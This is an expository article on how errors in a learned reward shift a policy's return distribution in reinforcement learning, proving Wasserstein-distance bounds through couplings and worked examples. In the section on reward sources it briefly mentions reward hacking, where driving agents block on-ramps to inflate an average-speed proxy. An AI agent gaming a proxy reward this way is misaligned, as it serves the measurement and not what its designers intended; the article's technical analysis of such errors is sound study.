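# How Errors in a Learned Reward Change the Distribution of Returns in Reinforcement Learning

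## Rewards, returns and the distance between two distributions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that bring a high total reward. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, meant to express what the designer wants. Somebody has to write the reward function down or estimate it from data, and the result is often slightly wrong. An error in the reward for single steps carries over into the total for the whole episode. Because chance plays a part in most episodes, that total is random, so the error changes the probability distribution of the total. Measuring this change requires some notation and a way to measure the distance between distributions.

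### The decision process

The usual model is a Markov decision process, here with a fixed number of steps. This section uses the notation of *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), a paper about training agents to copy an expert's attitude to risk. The process has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state and a horizon H, which is the number of steps in an episode. At step h, the agent is in state sₕ, takes an action aₕ and receives a reward rₕ(sₕ, aₕ) between 0 and 1. The environment then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, action and step, which is what "Markov" means. For now, the same action in the same state at the same step always gives the same reward.

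A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. Under a Markovian policy the choice depends only on the current state and the step number, while under a history-dependent policy it may also depend on all earlier states and actions. An agent that gambles until it has collected three points and then plays safe follows a history-dependent policy, unless the state includes the score. Lazzati and Metelli leave past rewards out of the history. This loses no information because the rewards aren't random, so the earlier states and actions already determine them.

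One run of a policy produces a trajectory ω, the full sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H. Its return is the sum of its rewards:

G(ω; r) = r₁(s₁, a₁) + r₂(s₂, a₂) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H)

The return of a trajectory is a number between 0 and H. A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every trajectory, and so the distribution of returns. The probability of a return g is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories whose return is g. The mean of this distribution is the expected return, which most reinforcement learning algorithms try to maximise. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) argues that the full distribution should be central too. It also stresses that the spread of the distribution comes from chance in the agent's interaction with the environment, not from ignorance about how the environment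 works.

### Two policies with the same average

In a ten-step episode, a steady policy receives a reward of 0.5 at every step, so its return is always 5. A gambling policy also receives 0.5 at the first step, but its first action leads, with equal probability, either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at each of the nine remaining steps or to a state that gives no reward. Its return is 9.5 or 0.5, and the average is again 5. The average gives no reason to prefer either policy, but someone who needs a return of at least 2 has reason to prefer the steady one, because the gambling policy falls short half the time.

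*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the preferred action depends on the criterion. A safe action gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. A risky action gives a reward of 1, but each use carries a 1% chance of moving the agent to a state where the reward is −10 at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the risky action has a slightly higher expected return, 0.917 compared with 0.826 for playing safe once and then taking the risk. Under a criterion that weights bad outcomes exponentially, the risky action scores about −47.6 and the safe one 0.

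*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same trade-off in an applied problem, comparing a policy trained to maximize mean return with one trained under a variance penalty. The penalty cut the probability of a negative return, which in that problem means a mission loss, from 12.9% to 7.5%. The worst return in 12,000 evaluations improved from −22.6 to −14.8. The penalty also reduced the mean return by about a quarter, and most of that reduction came from the upper part of the distribution, which contains the successful high-risk inspections. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the operator, and comparing only the two means would show the lower expected return but not the lower risk.

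### Where a wrong reward comes from

Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the one in use. The uniform reward error is the largest gap between them:

ε = the maximum of |rₕ(s, a) − r̂ₕ(s, a)| over all states s, actions a and steps h

The entry with the largest error sets ε for the whole function, even if the policy never reaches that entry's state. The sign of the error doesn't matter.

The oldest source of error is designing the reward by hand. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, mention a driving task that uses average speed as a proxy for good traffic flow, where vehicles can raise the average by blocking the highway on-ramps. They count a reward as misspecified only if its optimal policy does worse under the true reward than the best available policy. A broader definition, any difference between the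 reward used and the reward intended, suits a fixed policy better because nobody is optimising anything yet.

Designers can also learn the reward from people's demonstrations or ratings. From demonstrations, an algorithm infers what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, point out that people may neglect some aspect of a task because it is physically awkward or because they have too much else to attend to. The demonstrations then don't determine the reward for that aspect, so the learned function can be wrong there. When learning from ratings, chatbot developers commonly train the language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Its predictions are only a proxy for those preferences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes earlier research in which people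 often rated how good an action was compared with the best one available. An algorithm that treats such ratings as immediate rewards can also learn the wrong reward function, one that encourages the agent to linger in states worth nothing.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies these errors by their effect on the true reward during training and proves that some are harmless and some even help. Because ε measures only the size of an error, it is a poor guide to what a particular error will do, but a reasonable basis for a guarantee that has to hold for every error of a given size.

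The designer knows ε in advance only when the error comes from rounding, not from ratings or demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to the nearest multiple of a step size θ, so with θ = 0.1, no reward changes by more than 0.05. Rounding also limits the running total to about H/θ different values, where H is the horizon. Without it, every trajectory could have a different total, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with H.

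### The Wasserstein distance in three forms

Suppose μ and ν are two return distributions, such as those of one policy under r and under r̂. We can picture each as a pile of sand spread along the number line, with a total weight of 1. The 1-Wasserstein distance, W1, is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is weight times distance moved. In 1781, Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem of moving earth.

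The formal version uses couplings. A coupling is a way of drawing two numbers X and Y together so that X on its own has distribution μ and Y on its own has distribution ν. The rule connecting X to Y is otherwise free. Then

W1(μ, ν) = the smallest value of E|X − Y| over all couplings

where E stands for the average. Drawing X and Y independently is always a valid coupling, though usually a wasteful one. As Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, note, any coupling at all gives an upper bound on the distance, so a single well-chosen coupling can settle how far apart two distributions can be at most.

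For example, let μ be the distribution of a return that is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and let ν be the distribution of a return that is 1 with probability 0.4 and 10 with probability 0.6. One plan for turning μ into ν leaves the weight of 0.5 at 10 in place, moves 0.4 from 0 to 1, and moves the remaining 0.1 from 0 to 10. Multiplying each weight by the distance it moves and adding the results gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.4, so W1 is at most 1.4.

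Returns are single numbers, and for distributions on a line there is a formula that needs no search over plans. Let F(x) be the probability under μ of a return of x or less, and let F′(x) be the same for ν. These are the cumulative distribution functions. Their inverses, the quantile functions q(t) and q′(t), give the return below which a fraction t of the probability lies. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, sets out the identity

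W1(μ, ν) = ∫ |F(x) − F′(x)| dx = ∫₀¹ |q(t) − q′(t)| dt

Both integrals measure the area between two curves, the first with returns on the horizontal axis and the second with probabilities. The quantile version also gives the best coupling: X = q(t) and Y = q′(t), with a single t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This matches the worst episodes with the worst and the best with the best. In the example, F is 0.5 from 0 up to 10, while F′ is 0 up to 1 and 0.4 from 1 to 10. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.4, so no plan has a smaller average distance than the one in the example. Wu adds that nothing this direct exists for distributions in higher dimensions.

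The third form replaces plans by test functions. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y| for all x and y, so that its value never changes faster than its argument. Then

W1(μ, ν) = the largest value of E f(X) − E f(Y) over all 1-Lipschitz functions f

Under any coupling, E f(X) − E f(Y) is the average of f(X) − f(Y), which cannot exceed the average of |X − Y|. Every test function therefore gives a lower bound on W1, just as every coupling gives an upper bound. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, which is harder to prove, states that the best lower bound always equals the best upper bound. For the pair above, f(x) = −x gives the best lower bound, since the means are 5 and 6.4 and differ by exactly 1.4.

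The steady and gambling policies have the same mean, so f(x) = x shows no difference between them, but f(x) = |x − 5| does. Its average is 4.5 for the gambling policy and 0 for the steady one. This difference equals the W1 distance, because the only possible coupling moves all the weight by 4.5. This form of the distance is also the most useful for applications, because a bound on W1 limits the change in the average of every 1-Lipschitz function, including the mean. A similar argument applies to tail measures such as CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes.

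### From the average gap to the worst gap

W1 averages the distance moved, so it can be small even when a few moves are very long. The ∞-Wasserstein distance, W∞, measures only the longest move. For distributions on finitely many values, *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance* (2025) defines it as the longest movement of weight in a plan, minimized over all plans. In the example, W∞ is 10 because μ puts 0.5 at zero and ν puts only 0.4 at one, so the remaining 0.1 must move the full width under any plan.

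Between the two lies a family of distances Wp, one for each number p ≥ 1, which minimise the p-th root of the average of |X − Y| to the power p. Larger p puts more weight on long moves. Santambrogio (2010), in *Introduction to Optimal Transport Theory*, derives their order from Jensen's inequality:

W1 ≤ Wp ≤ W∞

In the example, W1 = 1.4, W2 ≈ 3.2 and W∞ = 10. Wp rises towards W∞ as p grows, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that W∞ is both the limit and the supremum of the family. An upper bound on W∞ is therefore an upper bound on every Wp. Because returns lie between 0 and H, a small W1 forces Wp to be small for every finite p, by an inequality that Santambrogio also gives, but it puts no useful limit on W∞.

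### Why not total variation

A more familiar way to compare distributions is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. It does not depend on how far apart the returns are. Suppose that a policy earns 0.5 at each of ten steps, so its return is always 5, and that the learned reward is too high by 0.001 everywhere. The return under the learned reward is always 5.01. The probability that the return is exactly 5 falls from 1 to 0, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. W1 is 0.01, the difference between the two returns.

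| Two return distributions | W1 | W∞ | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for certain; 5.01 for certain | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0 or 10 at even odds; 1 with probability 0.4, 10 with probability 0.6 | 1.4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0 or 10 at even odds; 0 with probability 0.499, 10 with probability 0.501 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 |

The last row, a variant of an example in Santambrogio's notes, reverses the first. The possible returns stay the same and their probabilities change slightly, as they might if somebody had misjudged a transition probability. Total variation is tiny, W∞ is as large as it can be, and W1 is again 0.01. A small total variation distance implies a small W1, because no probability mass has to move further than H. The first row shows that the converse is false.

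A reward error looks like the first row. If the error per step shrinks from 0.001 to 0.000001, the total variation distance is still 1, so no useful guarantee in total variation can improve as the learned reward gets better. A guarantee that does improve needs a distance that depends on the size of the gaps between returns. The choice of distance also matters elsewhere in reinforcement learning. Bellemare and colleagues proved that the standard recursive update for the return distribution of a fixed policy brings any two candidate distributions closer together in Wasserstein distance, and they cite an older result that it does not always do so in total variation.

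If the learned reward is within ε of the true one at every state, action and step, a policy's return distribution can move by at most Hε in both W1 and W∞. The question is then what this limit guarantees about average returns, bad outcomes and policies optimised for the wrong reward.

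## How a reward error shifts the returns of a fixed policy

Lazzati and Metelli prove the limit of Hε as a supporting lemma in the appendix to their paper, where they need it to show that rounding the reward does little harm. The lemma covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, any policy, including history-dependent ones, and any two reward functions r and r̂. Write η(r) for the policy's return distribution under r. Then

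W1(η(r), η(r̂)) ≤ H · max |rₕ(s, a) − r̂ₕ(s, a)| = Hε

where the maximum runs over all states, actions and steps. In a ten-step episode with ε = 0.01, the two distributions are at most 0.1 apart. The number of states and actions makes no difference, and neither does the amount of chance in the environment. Lazzati and Metelli assume rewards between 0 and 1, but no step of the proof depends on that range.

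### Scoring one trajectory twice

The shortest proof uses a coupling. Run the policy once, record the trajectory ω, and score it with both rewards:

X = G(ω; r) and Y = G(ω; r̂)

The policy and the environment produce ω without consulting either reward. X on its own therefore has distribution η(r), and Y on its own has distribution η(r̂), so the pair is a valid coupling. The gap between the two scores is

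|X − Y| = |Σₕ (rₕ(sₕ, aₕ) − r̂ₕ(sₕ, aₕ))| ≤ Σₕ |rₕ(sₕ, aₕ) − r̂ₕ(sₕ, aₕ)| ≤ Hε

The first inequality holds because errors of opposite sign cancel when summed. The second holds because each of the H terms is at most ε. The gap is therefore at most Hε on every trajectory, and so is the average gap. W1 is the smallest average gap over all couplings, so it can't be larger than the average gap under this coupling.

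Sharing the randomness in this way is a common technique. For example, *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) bounds the Wasserstein distance between the random outcomes of taking the same action from two different starting points by feeding the same noise into both.

The argument gives a stronger result than the lemma, because it bounds the gap between the two returns on every trajectory, not only on average. This coupling moves no return by more than Hε, so W∞ is at most Hε, and therefore so is Wp for every p ≥ 1.

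The bound on W∞ is stronger than the same bound on W1, which matters when rare episodes are important. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1. A W1 distance of at most 0.1 would still allow a thousandth of the probability to move by 100, from the best possible return to the worst. The W∞ bound rules this out because it means the two distributions can be matched with no probability moving by more than 0.1.

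### The proof with test functions

Lazzati and Metelli use a longer argument, based on the form of W1 that uses 1-Lipschitz test functions. Let P(ω) be the probability that the policy produces the trajectory ω, and let p(g) and p̂(g) be the probabilities of a return g under r and r̂.

1. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, W1 is the largest value of Σ f(g) p(g) − Σ f(g) p̂(g) over all 1-Lipschitz functions f. The sums are finite, because there are finitely many trajectories and each has one return under each reward.

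2. The probability p(g) is the sum of P(ω) over all trajectories with G(ω; r) = g. Going through the returns, and for each return through its trajectories, reaches every trajectory exactly once. The first sum therefore equals Σ P(ω) f(G(ω; r)), taken over trajectories. In the same way, the second equals Σ P(ω) f(G(ω; r̂)).

3. Both sums now run over the same trajectories with the same probabilities, so they combine into Σ P(ω) [f(G(ω; r)) − f(G(ω; r̂))].

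4. Because f is 1-Lipschitz, the difference in brackets is at most |G(ω; r) − G(ω; r̂)|. The function f has now disappeared, so there is nothing left to maximise over, and W1 ≤ Σ P(ω) |G(ω; r) − G(ω; r̂)|.

5. Each return is a sum of H rewards, so the difference between the returns is at most the sum of the H single-step differences, each taken without its sign.

6. Replace the difference at each step h by the largest difference that any state and action has at that step. The result no longer depends on ω. Since the probabilities P(ω) add up to 1, what remains is Σₕ max |rₕ(s, a) − r̂ₕ(s, a)|, with the maximum over states and actions.

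7. None of these H maxima exceeds ε, so their sum is at most Hε.

The right-hand side in step 4 is the average gap between the two scores of a single trajectory, and the two proofs are the same from there on. The coupling proof reaches this average gap directly from the definition of W1. The other proof needs the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem and gives no bound on W∞. *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance* points out that W1 is the minimum of a minimum-cost flow problem, while W∞ is not. This kind of flow problem is linear, and the test functions come from its dual.

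The bound in Step 6 can be much smaller than Hε. If the learned reward is wrong by 0.1 at the first of ten steps and correct afterwards, the sum of the maxima is 0.1, while Hε is 1.

### A three-step example

Suppose a policy tosses a coin at the first step to choose between two actions, each of which leads along a fixed path. Path A has true rewards of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8, and path B has 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. One learned reward is 0.1 too low wherever the true reward is 0.8, and 0.1 too high wherever it is 0.1. Another is 0.1 too high everywhere. Both have ε = 0.1, so they have the same bound of 0.3.

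| Reward | Return on path A | Return on path B | W1 from the true returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0 |
| Learned, errors of both signs | 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.6 | 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Learned, 0.1 too high everywhere | 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.0 | 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.3 | 0.3 |

With errors of both signs, the best coupling matches 1.7 with 1.6 and 1.0 with 1.1, so every move has length 0.1. The mean return is 1.35 under both rewards, so comparing means would not reveal the error. The error does show up in the average of the test function f(x) = |x − 1.35|, which is 0.35 under the true reward and 0.25 under the learned one. This difference of 0.1 confirms that no coupling has a shorter average move.

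W1 is a third of the bound here because the errors partly cancel along each path. On path A they are −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, which add up to −0.1. The average gap in step 4 includes this cancellation, but step 5 uses the errors' absolute values, so the final bound is 0.3.

When the learned reward is 0.1 too high everywhere, the errors add up over the three steps. Both returns and their mean rise by 0.3, and W1 equals the bound exactly, so no smaller multiple of ε could hold for every three-step problem. A constant offset also makes W1 equal the bound for any number of steps H, so a bound that depends on the reward error only through ε must include the factor H.

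### Identical distributions from a wrong reward

A small ε guarantees that the two return distributions are close, but they can also be close when ε is large. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in a one-step episode. The true reward is 0 for the first action and 1 for the second, and the learned reward swaps them. Then ε = 1, the largest possible value for rewards between 0 and 1, and every episode receives the wrong return. Yet the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability under both rewards, so W1 and W∞ are both 0.

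In this case, scoring each trajectory under both rewards is a poor coupling because the two returns differ by 1 in every episode. A better coupling pairs each episode in which the policy takes the first action with one in which it takes the second. The Wasserstein distance allows this pairing because a return distribution records how often each return occurs, not which trajectory produced it.

A matching histogram of returns is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is right. Comparing each episode's returns under the true and learned rewards would reveal the swap. Testing a different policy would also reveal it, since a policy that always takes the second action has a return of 1 under the true reward and 0 under the learned one.

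Even an episode-by-episode comparison doesn't reveal errors that cancel within an episode. Suppose the learned reward is 0.1 too high at the first step and 0.1 too low at the second, for every state and action. Every trajectory then has the correct total reward, so every fixed policy has the correct return distribution, although ε is 0.1.

### Errors in the transitions

The lemma compares two rewards in the same environment. An agent that plans with a learned world model, a program that predicts the result of each action, usually has errors in the transition probabilities as well. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, bound the combined effect on the expected return. Suppose every reward is wrong by at most ε and every next-state distribution by at most δ in total variation. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected return J in the true environment and the expected return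 Ĵ in the model satisfy

|J − Ĵ| ≤ Hε + ½H(H − 1)δ

The first term comes from the reward error and the second from the transition error. The second grows with the square of the horizon because a wrong transition can change all the rewards that follow it. For H = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.45.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) bounds the W1 distance between the full return distributions when only the transitions differ. A coupling gives the result here too, but it needs two trajectories, one for each set of transition probabilities, which stay together for as long as possible. The chance that they separate after step h is at most the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions. Once they have separated, each of the H − h remaining rewards can differ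 by up to 1. Multiplying the chance of separating by the largest possible difference in the remaining rewards, and summing over all steps, gives at most ½H(H − 1)δ, the same term as for the mean. When rewards and transitions are both wrong, the W1 distance is at most the sum of the reward and transition terms, by the triangle inequality.

W∞ has no comparable bound for transition errors. A reward error changes the return of each trajectory a little, while a transition error changes how often trajectories occur. Even a small error in a transition probability can therefore require moving a small amount of probability from the lowest return to the highest.

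### Where the reward has to be accurate

Lazzati and Metelli take the maximum error over all states and actions, but the coupling only involves trajectories that the policy can produce. An error in a state that the policy never reaches doesn't affect its returns, so the bound still holds if ε is the largest error among the state-action pairs that the policy reaches with positive probability at the step in question.

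For W1, rare errors also count for less. The occupancy measure dₕ(s, a) is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. Averaging the single-step errors over trajectories gives

W1(η(r), η(r̂)) ≤ Σₕ Σ dₕ(s, a) |rₕ(s, a) − r̂ₕ(s, a)|

where the inner sum runs over states and actions. If the reward is wrong by 1 in a single state, and the policy visits that state once in every thousand episodes, W1 is at most 0.001. W∞ can still be 1, because the return in that rare episode may be wrong by 1. For the expected return there is an exact formula: with the transitions correct, the identity that Zhu and colleagues prove says that the change in the mean is the same weighted sum with the signs kept.

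The weighted bound holds only for the policy whose occupancy measure supplies the weights. Zhu and colleagues extend it to similar policies. If two policies' action probabilities differ by at most κ in total variation in every state, their occupancy measures at step h differ by at most hκ. When only the reward is wrong, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this adds at most (1 + 2 + … + H)κ = ½H(H + 1)κ to the bound. For H = 10 and κ = 0.01, this term is 0.55, which is large compared with most reward errors of interest.

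Data from the old policy gives no information about the reward for an action that only the new policy takes. A uniform bound is harder to establish, but it covers every fixed policy, including those nobody has tried.

The lemma also assumes that the state, action and step determine the reward and that rewards are not discounted, though the argument needs only small changes for random and discounted rewards.

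### Policies that read their own reward

The policy must also be a fixed function of states and actions. A history-dependent policy can act on the score so far, but the same history can have different scores under r and r̂. If the agent that gambles until it has three points counts points with whichever reward is in use, it may follow different policies under the two rewards.

One example is a ten-step episode in which the first step has a true reward of 0.5 and a learned reward of 0.499, whatever the agent does. The two rewards agree at every other step. At the second step, the agent chooses between investing, which gives a reward of 1 at each of the nine remaining steps, and waiting, which gives none. It invests if its total reward so far is at least 0.5, as a cautious agent might once it has built up a reserve.

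An agent that observes the true reward gets a score of 0.5, invests, and ends with a return of 9.5, while an agent that observes the learned reward gets 0.499, waits, and ends with 0.499. The returns differ by 9.001, although the bound for a fixed policy would be Hε = 0.01. The second agent's return is only 0.5 even under the true reward, so the loss is real. Making ε smaller doesn't help, because the agent waits whenever the learned reward is below 0.5 by any amount.

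Both proofs fail because the two agents follow different trajectories. The proofs can no longer score one shared trajectory with both rewards, and the sums in step 3 no longer have the same probabilities. By the triangle inequality, the difference in returns is at most the change due to behaviour plus the change due to rescoring. The change in behaviour, measured with the true reward, lowers the return from 9.5 to 0.5. The lemma limits only the change from rescoring the second agent's trajectory with the learned reward, which lowers the return from 0.5 to 0.499.

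Zhu and colleagues give a one-step example of the same problem. Three actions have true rewards of 0, 0 and c, and the learned model raises the first reward to ε. The agent takes the second action if the model gives the first a positive reward, and the third action otherwise. No fixed policy's expected return changes by more than ε, but the agent loses c because it takes the second action instead of the third. They conclude that no bound that shrinks to zero with ε can hold for every rule that turns a model into behaviour. If the two branches of the rule are swapped, the model's error leads the agent to the third action. Optimising a policy for the learned reward also lets the reward affect behaviour, and needs a separate analysis.

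The failure also appears when the state is the full observed history, including any rewards the agent has seen, which Zhu and colleagues allow. In the investing example, the history after the first step contains 0.5 in one case and 0.499 in the other. These histories always differ, so the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions is 1. A reward error of 0.001 thus produces the largest possible transition error, and the term ½H(H − 1)δ gives no useful bound.

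The sharp threshold is what makes the damage independent of ε. Zhu and colleagues mention that a continuity assumption could exclude their example, and for agents that read their score such an assumption does give a bound. Suppose a change of x in the score changes the action probabilities by at most Lx in total variation. Run two copies of the agent, one reading each reward, and let them share their random draws so that they stay together for as long as possible. While they are together, their scores before step h differ by at most (h − 1)ε, so the chance that they choose different actions at step h is at most L(h − 1)ε. A separation at step h can affect H − h + 1 rewards, each by at most 1. Adding everything up gives

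W1 ≤ Hε + Lε · (H − 1)H(H + 1)/6

For H = 10, L = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.175. It goes to zero with ε, but it grows with the cube of the horizon. It also doesn't extend to W∞, because two copies can end up far apart once they separate, even if they rarely do.

The simplest way to keep the original bound is to compute the policy's input from the same reward, whichever reward is used to score the episodes. Lazzati and Metelli use policies that depend on the running total of the rounded reward. Earlier states and actions determine that total, so the policy doesn't change when they score its episodes with the unrounded reward, and the lemma applies. The algorithm in *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) plans with rounded rewards, then rounds each reward it observes in the real environment before passing it to the policy. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement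 Learning* (2022) likewise takes a policy that depends on a rounded running total and adapts it to the original problem.

Rounding the rewards changes the possible running totals, so the original and rounded problems have different sets of policies. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) addresses this in its proof by matching each policy in one problem with a suitable counterpart in the other before comparing them.

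The choice of score also matters after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) discusses agents that include their accumulated reward in the state and so still need rewards after deployment. It describes an earlier proposal by Vamplew and colleagues, in which the agent learns a model of the expected rewards and uses the model's running total during training instead of the rewards it actually receives. The same model could supply the total after deployment. If the model stays unchanged, the policy remains a fixed function of states and actions, and the Hε bound applies to it. If an agent instead learns its thresholds from true rewards and switches to a learned model at deployment, even a very small error in the model can change its actions.

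## Random rewards and discounted returns

The same action in the same state can bring different rewards on different occasions. Two people may give the same answer different ratings, for instance. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention robots that handle fragile objects, where uncertain contact makes the reward vary. Each state, action and step then has a probability distribution of rewards, called a reward law. Write ρₕ(s, a) for the true law and ρ̂ₕ(s, a) for the learned one. The uniform reward error becomes

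ε = the maximum of Wp(ρₕ(s, a), ρ̂ₕ(s, a)) over all states s, actions a and steps h

If every law puts all its probability on a single number, this distance is |rₕ(s, a) − r̂ₕ(s, a)|, so the definition for fixed rewards is a special case.

### Coupling the rewards

The coupling proof for fixed rewards computes two returns from the same trajectory, one with the true reward and one with the learned reward. When rewards are random, each return also depends on random reward draws, and the two sets of draws should be as close together as their distributions allow. We assume that the policy doesn't observe the rewards and that, given the trajectory, rewards at different steps are independent, each drawn from the distribution for its state, action and step. The coupling is constructed in three steps.

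1. Run the policy once and record the trajectory ω.
2. At each step h, draw a fresh number Uₕ uniformly between 0 and 1. Let Rₕ be the quantile of the true law at Uₕ, and R̂ₕ the quantile of the learned law at the same Uₕ. This quantile coupling is the best one for every p.
3. Let X be the sum of the rewards Rₕ, and Y the sum of the rewards R̂ₕ.

X has the true return distribution and Y has the learned one. Minkowski's inequality, which is the triangle inequality for averages of p-th powers, then gives

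Wp(η, η̂) ≤ (E|X − Y|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ Σₕ (E|Rₕ − R̂ₕ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ Hε

The last inequality holds because the average of |Rₕ − R̂ₕ|ᵖ is at most εᵖ, whichever state and action the trajectory reaches at step h. For p = ∞, every gap |Rₕ − R̂ₕ| is at most ε, so the sum is at most Hε.

When rewards are random, ε depends on p, sometimes heavily, whereas the same ε worked for every p when rewards were fixed. Suppose the true reward is always 0 and the learned reward is 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. The two reward distributions are 0.01 apart in W1, 0.1 in W2 and 1 in W∞. Over 100 steps, this bounds the distance between the return distributions by 1, 10 and 100. If the rewards are drawn independently, the actual distances are 1, about 1.4 and 100. The W2 bound is loose because it allows for all the errors falling in the same episodes, while independent draws spread them across episodes.

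### Discounting

With a discount factor γ below 1, the reward at step h counts γʰ⁻¹ times as much as the first one, and so does the gap at that step. Adding up the discounted gaps gives

Wp(η, η̂) ≤ ε(1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹) = ε(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)

However long the episode lasts, this is at most ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01, the bounds are as follows.

| Discount factor | 10 steps | 100 steps | No final step |
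|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.634 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | no finite bound |

An infinite discounted sum of rewards has a distribution only if it converges. Bounded rewards guarantee this. *On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation* (Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel, 2022) gives the exact condition for unbounded rewards. It is enough that log |R|, counted as zero when |R| ≤ 1, has a finite mean for every state and action, and even some rewards with an infinite mean satisfy this. The coupling proof still works for such rewards. The total of the discounted gaps between the coupled rewards has a finite mean, so if one of the two returns converges, the other does too, and the bound of ε/(1 − γ) applies.

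The classical result for expected returns is the simulation lemma. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) quotes it in the form

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

where V and V̂ are the expected discounted returns, ε_R is the error in the mean reward and ε_T is the error in the transition probabilities. With correct transitions only the first term remains, and its factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same as in the bound for the full distribution. The difference is in what each result assumes. The simulation lemma needs the mean rewards to be close, while the distributional bound needs the reward laws to be close.

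### The distributional Bellman operator

The discounted bound also has a proof that works one step at a time instead of along a whole trajectory. Take a process with no final step, whose reward laws and transition probabilities stay the same over time, and a stationary policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Let η now stand for a collection of guesses, one return distribution η(s, a) for each state and action. The distributional Bellman operator T, which Bellemare and colleagues analyse, turns these guesses into new ones. To draw from the new distribution at (s, a), draw

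- a reward R from the law at (s, a),
- a next state S′ from the transition probabilities,
- an action A′ from the policy in S′,
- a later return G from the current guess η(S′, A′),

and take R + γG. The true return distributions are a fixed point of T, which means that T leaves them unchanged, because a return is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step on.

In a process with one state and one action, let the reward be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let γ = 1/2. Starting from the guess that the return is always 0, applying the operator once gives the values 0 and 1 with equal probability. The second update gives 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, again with equal probability, and each further update doubles the number of values and halves the spacing between them. In the limit, the return is uniform between 0 and 2. The W∞ distance to this limit starts at 2 and halves with each update.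 The total variation distance stays at 1 because every guess puts all its probability on a finite set of values, and the limit gives any such set probability zero.

In general, let d be the maximal Wasserstein distance between two collections, the largest value of Wp over all states and actions. Bellemare and colleagues prove that

d(Tη, Tη′) ≤ γ d(η, η′)

and so T is a contraction with factor γ. To see why, apply T to both collections with the same reward, next state and next action, and draw the two later returns from their best coupling. The rewards cancel, which leaves γ times the gap between the later returns.

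Now let T̂ be the operator with the learned reward laws and the same transitions and policy. Let η and η̂ be the fixed points of T and T̂, the true and the learned return distributions. Then

d(η, η̂) = d(Tη, T̂η̂) ≤ d(Tη, Tη̂) + d(Tη̂, T̂η̂)

d(η, η̂) ≤ γ d(η, η̂) + ε

By contraction, the first term is at most γ d(η, η̂). In the second term, both operators act on the same collection, so a coupling can share everything except the reward, and the term is at most ε in Wp. If the rewards are bounded, d(η, η̂) is finite, and rearranging gives d(η, η̂) ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

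In the one-state example, suppose the learned reward is always 1/2, so its return is always 1. The W∞ distance between the true and learned reward distributions is 1/2, so the bound on the distance between the return distributions is 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1. The true return is uniform between 0 and 2, and its W∞ distance from the constant learned return of 1 is also 1, so the bound is exact here.

### Which policies each proof covers

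The coupling proof still covers history-dependent policies if the history includes only past states and actions. It must exclude rewards because an agent that reacts to random rewards may behave differently under the two laws. The fixed-point proof doesn't cover history-dependent policies because it requires a single return distribution for each state and action, and under such a policy that distribution can also depend on the past. Adding the whole history to the state would fix this but create infinitely many states.

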